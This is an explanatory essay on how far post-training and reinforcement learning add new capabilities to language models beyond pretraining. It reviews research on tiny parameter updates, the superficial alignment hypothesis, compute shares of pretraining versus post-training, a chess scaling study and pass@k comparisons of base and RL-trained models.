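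Teaching a model a large amount of new material evidently takes far more capacity than redirecting it. In Thinking Machines' supervised experiments, low-rank updates fell behind full training once the dataset held more information than the updates could store. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 instructions with answers in one setting and 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining in the other. Models trained with LoRA learned less of the new subject but also lost less of what they could do before.

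Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the trainable numbers much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds its update from parts of the frozen matrix itself:

W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

U, S and V come from a standard decomposition of W into its strongest directions. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the coefficients v₁ to v_u, which all the network's layers can share. Training 13 coefficients (26 bytes) with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 76% to 91%. The next table shows the results of training the same model on harder problems.

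| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

In this comparison, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, not 76%. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% figure from another study, so a good part of the 15-point gain in their best-known result may come from how they prompted and scored the model. The gains on the harder tests are more difficult to explain this way. On average, training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight, and training 196 gave 87%.

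Twenty-six bytes are too few to store the answers to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, let alone a method for solving them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this fact to derive guarantees about performance on unseen problems, compressing the RL update to as little as one number. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers, which are known to help with maths.

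The experiment limits this reasoning in several ways. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the 13 numbers don't measure how much a base model must change to reason well. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers for the same result and barely improved with fewer than five. The experiment tested only mathematics. The size of an update is also a poor measure of the training needed to find it. On GSM8K, training took three passes through the problems with four attempts at each problem per pass, or about 90,000 attempted solutions.

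A small update can also have large effects. Changing one line in a program's settings file can make the program delete files instead of copying them, if the code for deleting is already there. Similarly, the 13 shared coefficients alter the computation in every layer, and the result depends on the billions of frozen weights. Their small number shows that good mathematical performance was only a small update away from the model's existing behaviour, though the change in behaviour may still have been large.

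How small an update can be also depends on how the model is taught. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on written solutions instead of rewards, it scored 83% on GSM8K with an update of 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Reinforcement learning with 120 numbers reached 95%. They argue that a written solution mixes the method with incidental wording and the model has to imitate both, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer was right.

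### A thousand sample answers

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the general idea behind these results the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

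"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned all 65 billion weights of a LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts with good answers. Most came from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation although its training data contained none, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this.

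Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how alignment changes a model's choice of each token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 queries. At every position, they gave its base model the query and the chat model's answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly reflected style or caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "Thank", and they clustered near the start of the answer.

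A prompting method called URIAL steers base models without any training. It uses a fixed prompt with general instructions and three sample exchanges. The sample answers are carefully structured and friendly, and they end with a summary. Responses to 1,000 instructions were judged for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the versions their developers had trained as assistants.

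The token comparison makes alignment look more superficial than it is. At each step, the base model was continuing text that the chat model had already written, and one changed token can redirect everything after it. When someone asks for help with a burglary, an answer continues differently after "Sure" than after "cannot". If 6% of the tokens in a 200-token answer differ, there are 12 places where the two models' answers might diverge. Lin and colleagues show that the facts in the answers mostly came from pretraining, but which of these facts the model gives, and to whom, can still depend on the few tokens that changed.

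Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the early evidence came from chat, where style counts for a great deal. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, say, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy. When the researchers classified the mistakes in maths and in questions that take several steps to answer, they found that 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of format. Errors of reasoning kept falling as they added more.

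They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 maths problems. The first scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. Preference ratings can therefore fail to reflect a threefold difference in ability. This makes LIMA's results weaker evidence about capability, but they still show that a thousand examples can teach a model to behave as an assistant.

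Further gains from more data don't by themselves show that training is creating new capabilities, since the extra examples may only be eliciting what the base model could already do. If Morris and colleagues are right that learning from demonstrations is wasteful, some of the extra data may also go into copying the solution writers' phrasing. New knowledge is a clearer case of training adding something, because changing a model's style can't tell it who won an election held after its pretraining data ended. Raghavendra and colleagues tried to teach models 100 news events from after that point, and found that models already post-trained on multi-step questions made better use of the new information than base models did.

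### Measuring steering in bits

Prompts, trained numbers and sample answers are hard to compare with one another. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts them on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score when it can use the model's weights for free:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

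The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a LoRA update, along with the code to apply it. The model compresses any text in the program. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and an unlikely one takes many. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest would need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

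The experiments used versions of three open models from before mid-training, which made it less likely that deliberately added instruction data inflated the results. On GSM8K, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single photograph, brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

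The skill did not come from the adaptation alone. The best program found for an Olmo 3 7B with random weights solved 1.1% of the GSM8K problems, while the best for the pretrained version solved 67.6%. But reaching a model's best score could take a lot of information. SmolLM3, with three billion weights, reached its limit on GSM8K only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, because most of the necessary information was already in the weights. The post-training data included the training sets of both GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which may explain part of the effect.

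This framework partly reconciles Zhou and colleagues with their critics. A short program can produce most of the improvement on a task, while the last few points require much more information. The program lengths are only upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. Nobody can yet measure how long a program would have to be without the pretrained model, so it is unknown how much information the model contributes. Like Morris and colleagues' 26 bytes, the lengths also leave out the work of finding the program.

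Another definition counts a change as superficial only if it is confined to the last layer, which turns the network's features into word probabilities. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that such changes were enough to make a base model's answers safe and free of abuse, but left a large gap on maths and on questions that invite common misconceptions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replies that this restriction is arbitrary, since short prompts and small updates elsewhere in the network reach much higher maths scores. The papers disagree mostly about what counts as "superficial". In both sets of results, tone and caution change more easily than mathematical performance.

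In *Represented but misread* (2026), post-training largely preserved how models represented a text but changed how they used that representation, sometimes for the worse. Probes trained on a base model usually worked on its post-trained version, and vice versa. From the middle layers onward, swapping the two versions' internal states for a piece of text didn't even change the model's judgement of it. In some models, however, less of the relevant information was available after post-training at the point where the model gives its answer.

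Like linear probes, short programs can cover only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, since there are fewer than 2^b programs shorter than b bits. A short program is enough to turn a pretrained model to school maths, French or following instructions because pretraining text is full of them. A strange objective may also take only a sentence to state, but its length doesn't determine how well the model will pursue it.

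## How much computing goes into post-training, and what does the share show?

Small prompts and updates can redirect a pretrained model, but their size doesn't show how much work went into finding them. We can also compare pretraining and post-training by how much computing each takes. For at least two leading models, the later stages took more computing than the original pretraining. For years before that, post-training took so little that pretraining seemed bound to supply most of a model's competence.

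### Counting the operations

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Passing one token through a network with N weights takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as many again. Pretraining on T tokens therefore costs about

C_pretraining ≈ 6NT

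In RL the model first has to write its answers, at 2N operations per token, and then train on them, at 6N. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds these up to 8N. If developers use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, they also have to run every answer through a frozen copy of the starting model, which costs another 2N. So the cost of RL is about

C_RL ≈ 8NT to 10NT

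where T now counts the tokens in the model's attempts.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and N then counts only those active weights. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token. Suppose developers pretrain a model with 100 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens, then run RL over 1 trillion. Pretraining takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. RL takes 8 × 10²³, or about 9% as many, and would match pretraining at about 11 trillion tokens. Including the frozen copy raises the 9% to about 11%. The number of weights cancels out of this ratio, so it depends only on the token counts.

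Scoring the answers can add to the computing needed. A short program that checks a sum needs almost none, but some developers use another neural network as the judge. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a model with three billion weights on maths problems, dividing a fixed amount of computing between generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. When simple rules scored the answers, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their operations on updating the model. When a judge with seven billion weights scored each step of the reasoning, the figure was about 44%. Despite this difference, accuracy on two maths tests was 70% or 71% in both cases.

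The same number of operations can also take different amounts of chip time. In pretraining, a chip processes many tokens of existing text at once. When a model generates text, as it does in RL, it must produce each token before starting the next, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If the model in the example reached 25% in pretraining and 10% in RL, its RL would take 9% as many operations as its pretraining but 22% as much chip time.

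### What developers have disclosed

Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute to pretrain as to post-train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers' figures for particular models show how quickly this changed.

| Model | Year | Later training, relative to pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
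| InstructGPT | 2022 | under 2% | SFT and RL on GPT-3, in operations |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 0.2% | SFT and RL, in chip hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | about 5% | SFT and RL on DeepSeek-V3's base model, in chip hours |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | roughly equal | RL, with no exact number |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | over 10% | all post-training, in cost |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | over 100% | post-training on an existing base model |
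| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | about 570% | further pretraining and RL together |

The earlier figures come from OpenAI's and DeepSeek's technical papers. xAI wrote only that it had run Grok 4's RL at the scale of pretraining. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described labs' spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining, so Grok 4 was an exception when it came out a month later.

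The two highest figures are for models from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that for Composer 1.5 Cursor ran RL 20 times further than before on the same base model, and used more compute for post-training than the base model's pretraining had taken. Cursor built the next generation on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot (85 ÷ 15).

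Only some of that 85% is RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the previous version from the same base. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, then extended the model to longer inputs, did a short round of SFT, and finally ran RL. Composer 2.5 also went through continued pretraining, but Cursor has not published how it divided the compute. To exceed all the prediction training, old and new, RL alone would have to make up more than half of the total compute, or more than about 59% of what Cursor added. It may well do so, but the published figure doesn't establish it.

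The share also depends on who paid for the base model. Cursor paid nothing to train Kimi K2.5, so nearly all the computing it bought went into later stages. That share doesn't show how best to divide computing when training a model from scratch. *Thomson* (2026) recommends starting from an existing model to organisations that want their own without the most expensive stage of training. Its developers took an open model that had already been through post-training, changed its values, trained it on further documents and then applied DPO and RL. They add that after a few such rounds, the first model's origin matters little. "The share of post-training" also loses its clear meaning, because training by prediction and training by reward have alternated.

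Companies have disclosed little about training compute in the second half of 2026. In August Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it and that the two had just released Grok 4.6, but gave no breakdown of the training. Cursor had said earlier that it was working with SpaceXAI on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute. The partners will have to do that model's pretraining themselves, so the later stages' share of the compute could fall again.

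Post-training is no longer always a small addition to pretraining. It took a substantial minority of the compute for DeepSeek-V3.2. Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and Composer 1.5 used more for post-training than for pretraining. Anyone arguing that most competence comes from pretraining now needs evidence other than its share of compute.

### Why a share of compute isn't a share of competence

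The amount spent on post-training is poor evidence of how much it changes a model, because a small amount of training can have a large effect. Epoch AI gives an illustration. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the RL methods that appeared around September 2024, the same $2 million could produce an equally good model from only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. If it is even approximately right, a better way of spending 1% of the budget replaced $180 million of pretraining in this example. This helps to explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding with what was probably less training compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which would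 mean that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

Nor does a large amount of RL have to mean that the model has learned a lot. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that RL yields very little information for each operation. If a program marks each attempt only right or wrong, and the model succeeds with probability p, the mark carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

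The mark on an attempt carries one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, and 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2% or 98% of the time. Generating and training on an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 80,000N operations, for at most one bit. In pretraining, every token provides feedback. A token that the model gave a 25% probability carries two bits and takes 6N operations to train on. With these numbers, pretraining provides about 27,000 times as much information per operation. The trillion tokens of RL in the earlier example would amount to 100 million attempts, whose marks would fit into 12.5 megabytes.

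Developers have to work to get even that much. Partway through RL, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so it could learn very little from its marks. Cursor responded by selecting and creating harder problems throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rewrite that feature so that the original tests pass.

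However, the comparison in bits exaggerates the advantage of pretraining. Much of what surprises a model in ordinary text is useless to it, such as which surname a novelist picked, and no model could learn to predict some of it. A mark for a finished program carries information about what the developers want and about the model's own attempt, which no existing text could have contained. Morris and colleagues found with school maths that the right 26-byte update can help a good deal.

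Feedback can also give more information than a single score. If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, its final score over hundreds of steps barely reflects the mistake. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint where such an error occurred, such as a list of available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's next-token probabilities. It then trained the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This gives a target for every token in the passage, much as pretraining does.

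The amount of information a system receives from outside doesn't limit how skilled it can become. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a game's result carries less than two bits. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than earlier systems by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. It used a great deal of computing to work out what the rules imply. A language model practising on problems with checkable answers may do something similar, so Ord has shown that RL is an inefficient way to learn facts, but not that it can't build skill.

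Ord has also estimated the returns to RL from charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out the calculation. On a mathematics competition, letting the model write 100 times as much raised its score from about 20% to about 80%, while training it with 100 times as much RL raised its score from about 33% to about 66%. The slope for RL is roughly half as steep, so RL would need about 10,000 times as much compute for the same 60-point gain. (The rounded scores give a figure nearer 4,000.) Epoch AI replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the slopes rest on a handful of points, and that better algorithms have since more than doubled the RL slope in smaller experiments. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. Ord and Epoch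 AI agree that much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so part of the gain depends on using more compute each time someone uses the model.

Final training runs are a minor part of what companies spend on developing models. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the runs behind released models with all spending on research and development compute. The runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. They made up 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public. The estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. The rest of the money went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. If a developer runs a hundred trials to find out which problems are good to train on, the final run uses that finding, but its compute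 total leaves out the trials. Epoch AI points out that when a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, part of the smaller model's ability comes from compute that isn't counted in its own total. If the larger model was trained with RL, a smaller model pretrained on its output also picks up some of what the larger one learned that way.

A deeper problem with dividing competence between the stages is that their effects aren't additive. RL on a network with random weights would achieve next to nothing in language, because no attempt would earn a reward. But that doesn't mean pretraining accounts for everything a model can do after RL. A better-defined question is how the final result changes when you move compute from one stage to the other.

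### Varying both stages: an experiment with chess

Answering that question for large language models would mean training dozens of them from scratch. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead, where small models can play reasonably and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The full collection contained no English text and came to 54 billion tokens, at four tokens per move.

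The researchers then trained the models to write out their reasoning before moving, using only chess moves. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue. The researchers joined these into a reasoning trace, and a checker such as a chess engine picked the best continuation. SFT trained the models to produce the trace followed by that continuation. In RL the models tried further puzzles, eight attempts at a time, and received a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The final test had 1,480 puzzles in five levels of difficulty. The models rarely solved any at the hardest level, so the overall scores exclude that level.

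Shen and colleagues ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, starting each from several points in its pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. This let them find which split between pretraining and RL gave the best single-attempt score for any total compute budget. For the 20-million-weight model, the best RL share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Starting RL early on a poorly pretrained model wasted compute, because the extra RL didn't make up for the weaker start. Once the model had seen enough games, pretraining on more brought smaller and smaller gains, and RL became the better use of compute.

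The researchers summarised the results in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L is the prediction loss at the end of pretraining, and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ operations. The first term gives the score at that amount of RL and rises as the loss falls. The second term adds a fixed amount, g, to the score for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If g were 0.05, going from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations would raise the score by ten percentage points. The value of g was larger for models pretrained on more tokens, and slightly larger for bigger models.

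Pretraining loss strongly predicted the score after RL. The rank correlation between them, which would be 1 in size if the loss put the models in exactly the right order, was 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of RL and 0.99 at the largest. Because this comparison holds RL compute constant, most of the remaining differences should come from pretraining. With more RL, the scores followed the order of pretraining loss more closely, and the models with more pretraining also improved faster. This trend was not guaranteed, since more RL might have let the weaker models catch up and made their pretraining matter less.

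When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about two percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error for that model rose to nearly five. They also used the formula to estimate the best division at budgets and sizes they hadn't tried. The best RL share came to about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-weight model was the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-weight model was. A range of divisions gave almost the same score, but the whole range moved toward a larger RL share as budgets grew.

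When the models had sixteen attempts at each puzzle, however, RL raised the share solved at least once (pass@16) for the smallest of the four, quickly at first and then slowly. For the larger ones, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell a little, and using the same compute for pretraining often raised it more. RL mostly made these models reliable on puzzles they could already solve occasionally, while pretraining increased the number they could solve at all. Software agents may behave differently, since the *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that both the average score and the best of several attempts rose throughout RL. Its results do match the chess study's on another point: in a test on a smaller model, more continued pretraining on code led to a lower loss and then to a higher reward after the same amount of RL.

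The researchers could calculate the probability of every legal move, so they could also see why the scores were flat. If RL only sharpened a model's preferences, it would raise the probabilities of all moves to the same power and rescale them, so that the favourite gained at the expense of the rest. This pattern fitted the results only moderately well, and the amount of sharpening varied a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, more often as the puzzles became harder. These gains and losses can offset each other, leaving pass@16 about where it started.

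A model that makes a particular move with a probability just under 5% would still make it at least once in sixteen independent tries more than half the time. But it would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. Raising the probability of each move to 50% would increase the success rate to one in eight. So RL can make a large difference to a long task by making each step more likely, even if the model could already have taken every step. Whether that counts as a new ability is part of a wider dispute about RL.

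After RL, the models also considered more and better candidate moves in their reasoning traces, and more often chose the best one they had considered. They didn't look further ahead, and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

To test whether the pattern holds for text, the researchers pretrained a language model with a billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics, and ran SFT and RL from 14 checkpoints. Lower loss again predicted better results after RL, and longer pretraining again went with faster improvement. These experiments were still far smaller than the training of a leading model. The largest pretraining budget in the chess sweep was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/140,000 of the budget in the worked example above. Chess also has exact answers and requires no knowledge of the world, and Shen and colleagues warn against applying their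 percentages to language models.

The direction of the results is more likely to carry over than the percentages. In the chess models, pretraining largely determined how much a given amount of RL would achieve, yet as the compute budget grew, it was best to put more of it into RL. Both findings are compatible with using a lot of compute for post-training in a model whose competence still depends on what it learned by prediction. They fit less well with the idea that post-training only directs existing skills toward a goal, since a developer who believed that would have no reason to give it a third of the compute.

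## Can a base model already solve what its reinforcement-trained version solves?

If the base model could already solve the same problems now and then, RL may mainly improve reliability, even when it takes a third of the developer's compute. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish this from learning something new. They call everything a model can produce within a realistic budget its "accessible support". Elicitation makes behaviour within that set more likely, and capability creation enlarges the set. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, so even a very weak model would eventually write a correct proof if it had unlimited tries.

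On this definition, the type of training doesn't determine whether it creates a capability. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can teach behaviour the learner would never have produced, while RL may only make rare successes more common. Li and Liu expect RL to create capabilities mainly on tasks that need many unlikely steps in a row, and only with help such as search, tools or interaction with an environment.

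### Giving the base model more tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that RL mainly elicits abilities a model already has, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), including Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on six sets of maths problems, from school exercises to competition questions, and on programming problems and maths problems with pictures. They gave both versions of each model the same instructions, without worked examples, and sampled up to several hundred answers per problem, or 2,048 for the hardest competition questions.

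With one try per problem, the RL-trained models did better. But the base models' scores rose faster with more tries, and overtook those of the RL-trained models after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. In another comparison, the RL-trained model led by nearly 30% with one try, and the base model still overtook it with more. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

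Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms. With all six, the trained model's score on one try was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the base model's score on 256 tries. So even if RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, the models trained with these methods still couldn't reliably solve many of the problems the base model could solve within 256 tries.

Distillation, in which a model learns by SFT from the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of tries. A network of this size could therefore hold more skill than RL had given it. But the comparison doesn't show where that skill first came from, because DeepSeek had trained R1 with RL.

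### Why a reward can't reach an answer the model never writes

RL with a KL penalty has an ideal solution that shows what reweighting can do. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, and R(y) is the reward, the best new probability is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2. Each correct answer then gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over each wrong one. The table shows what happens to the total probability of a correct answer, and how often a group of 16 samples from the starting model would contain one.

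| Correct before RL | Correct after ideal reweighting | Groups of 16 with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 1% | 60% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 0.0016% |

Under the formula, a 1% success rate rises to 60%, but a one-in-a-million success stays very rare. Actual training can also only reward answers that the model has written. At one in a million, a developer would need about 62,500 groups of 16 answers to see one success on average, and the other groups would provide no signal. But because the model uses the same weights for every problem, practice on easier problems can raise its success rate on a hard one enough for rewards to start working.

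Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked which questions models gained or lost the ability to solve after RL. One model was ProRL, which Nvidia researchers trained with unusually long RL. On 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 8,192 tries at each, the later version of ProRL and its starting model both solved 2,388. ProRL alone solved 48, the starting model alone solved 175, and neither solved 793. Total losses also outnumbered total gains for all the other models they tested. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

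Some improvements in reliability were very large. In one set of puzzles, the model had to colour the points of a network so that linked points had different colours. ProRL solved 96% on its first try and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 tries both solved them all. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not strictly a base model, and some of what RL elicited from it may have come from earlier post-training.

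The losses show that RL does more than reweight. Ideal reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, and Wu and colleagues prove that this cannot lower pass@k. Actual RL strengthens whichever correct answers are sampled, and changing the model's weights affects other questions too. If a common method earns most of the rewards, a rarer one may become less likely, even though some other problem requires it.

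Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one by SFT and one by RL. On Minerva, the RL version solved 40.8% of problems with one try and the SFT version solved 36.0%. With 256 tries, the RL version solved 55.1% and the SFT version 66.9%. Across six benchmarks at 256 tries, RL reduced the number of problems solved on four, while SFT reduced it on none.

### Getting the same gains in other ways

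If RL mainly elicits abilities the starting model already has, other ways of drawing on that model should produce much of the same improvement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before RL and correctly afterwards, when it always picked the most probable token. When they instead sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model before RL, it solved all 29. These problems weren't far out of its reach, however, since a single sample was right 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved 60% of them within four samples.

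The same researchers studied a related model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal states into features people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on the model's states before, during and after RL, so each feature kept its meaning throughout. The features that RL strengthened most represented things like arithmetic symbols and breaks between steps. Adding these features to the original model's internal state raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, because short RL had mostly taught the model to present answers so that the marking program could find them. A further 2,000 steps of RL raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

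Presentation can't explain the results in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026). The researchers invented an arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They used SFT to teach one copy of a small Qwen model to work forward through the operations, another to work backward, and a third to use either method at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems. After RL on longer ones, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, but the third reached at least 95% because it had learned to choose the right method for each problem. RL also made the models better at carrying out a method over more steps, but the researchers saw no new methods.

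In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to match RL without any training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole answer to a power such as 4, which favours answers that were already likely. The usual practice is to sharpen the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with step A 40% of the time and step B 60% of the time. A always has the same continuation, while B has three equally likely ones. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the model would choose A 57% of the time. Squaring only the probabilities of the first step gives 0.16 against 0.36, so the model would choose A 31% of the time. Power sampling can therefore avoid a popular first step when each of the answers that follow from it is unlikely.

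Nobody can list all the possible answers, so the algorithm repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onward and tends to keep the more probable version. This takes much more computation per answer. Karan and Du report that the algorithm nearly matched RL on maths and beat it on programming problems unlike those used in the RL training, while keeping the answers varied.

The result doesn't seem to hold for harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on a Qwen3 base model with four billion weights. On MATH-500, a maths benchmark, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling brought no consistent gain, and more of its answers became repetitive or never reached a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues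 limited answers to 8,192 tokens, so the method might do better with a higher limit.

They then let the base model write the answers but replaced its next token with the RL-trained model's whenever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90% of the improvement from RL. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

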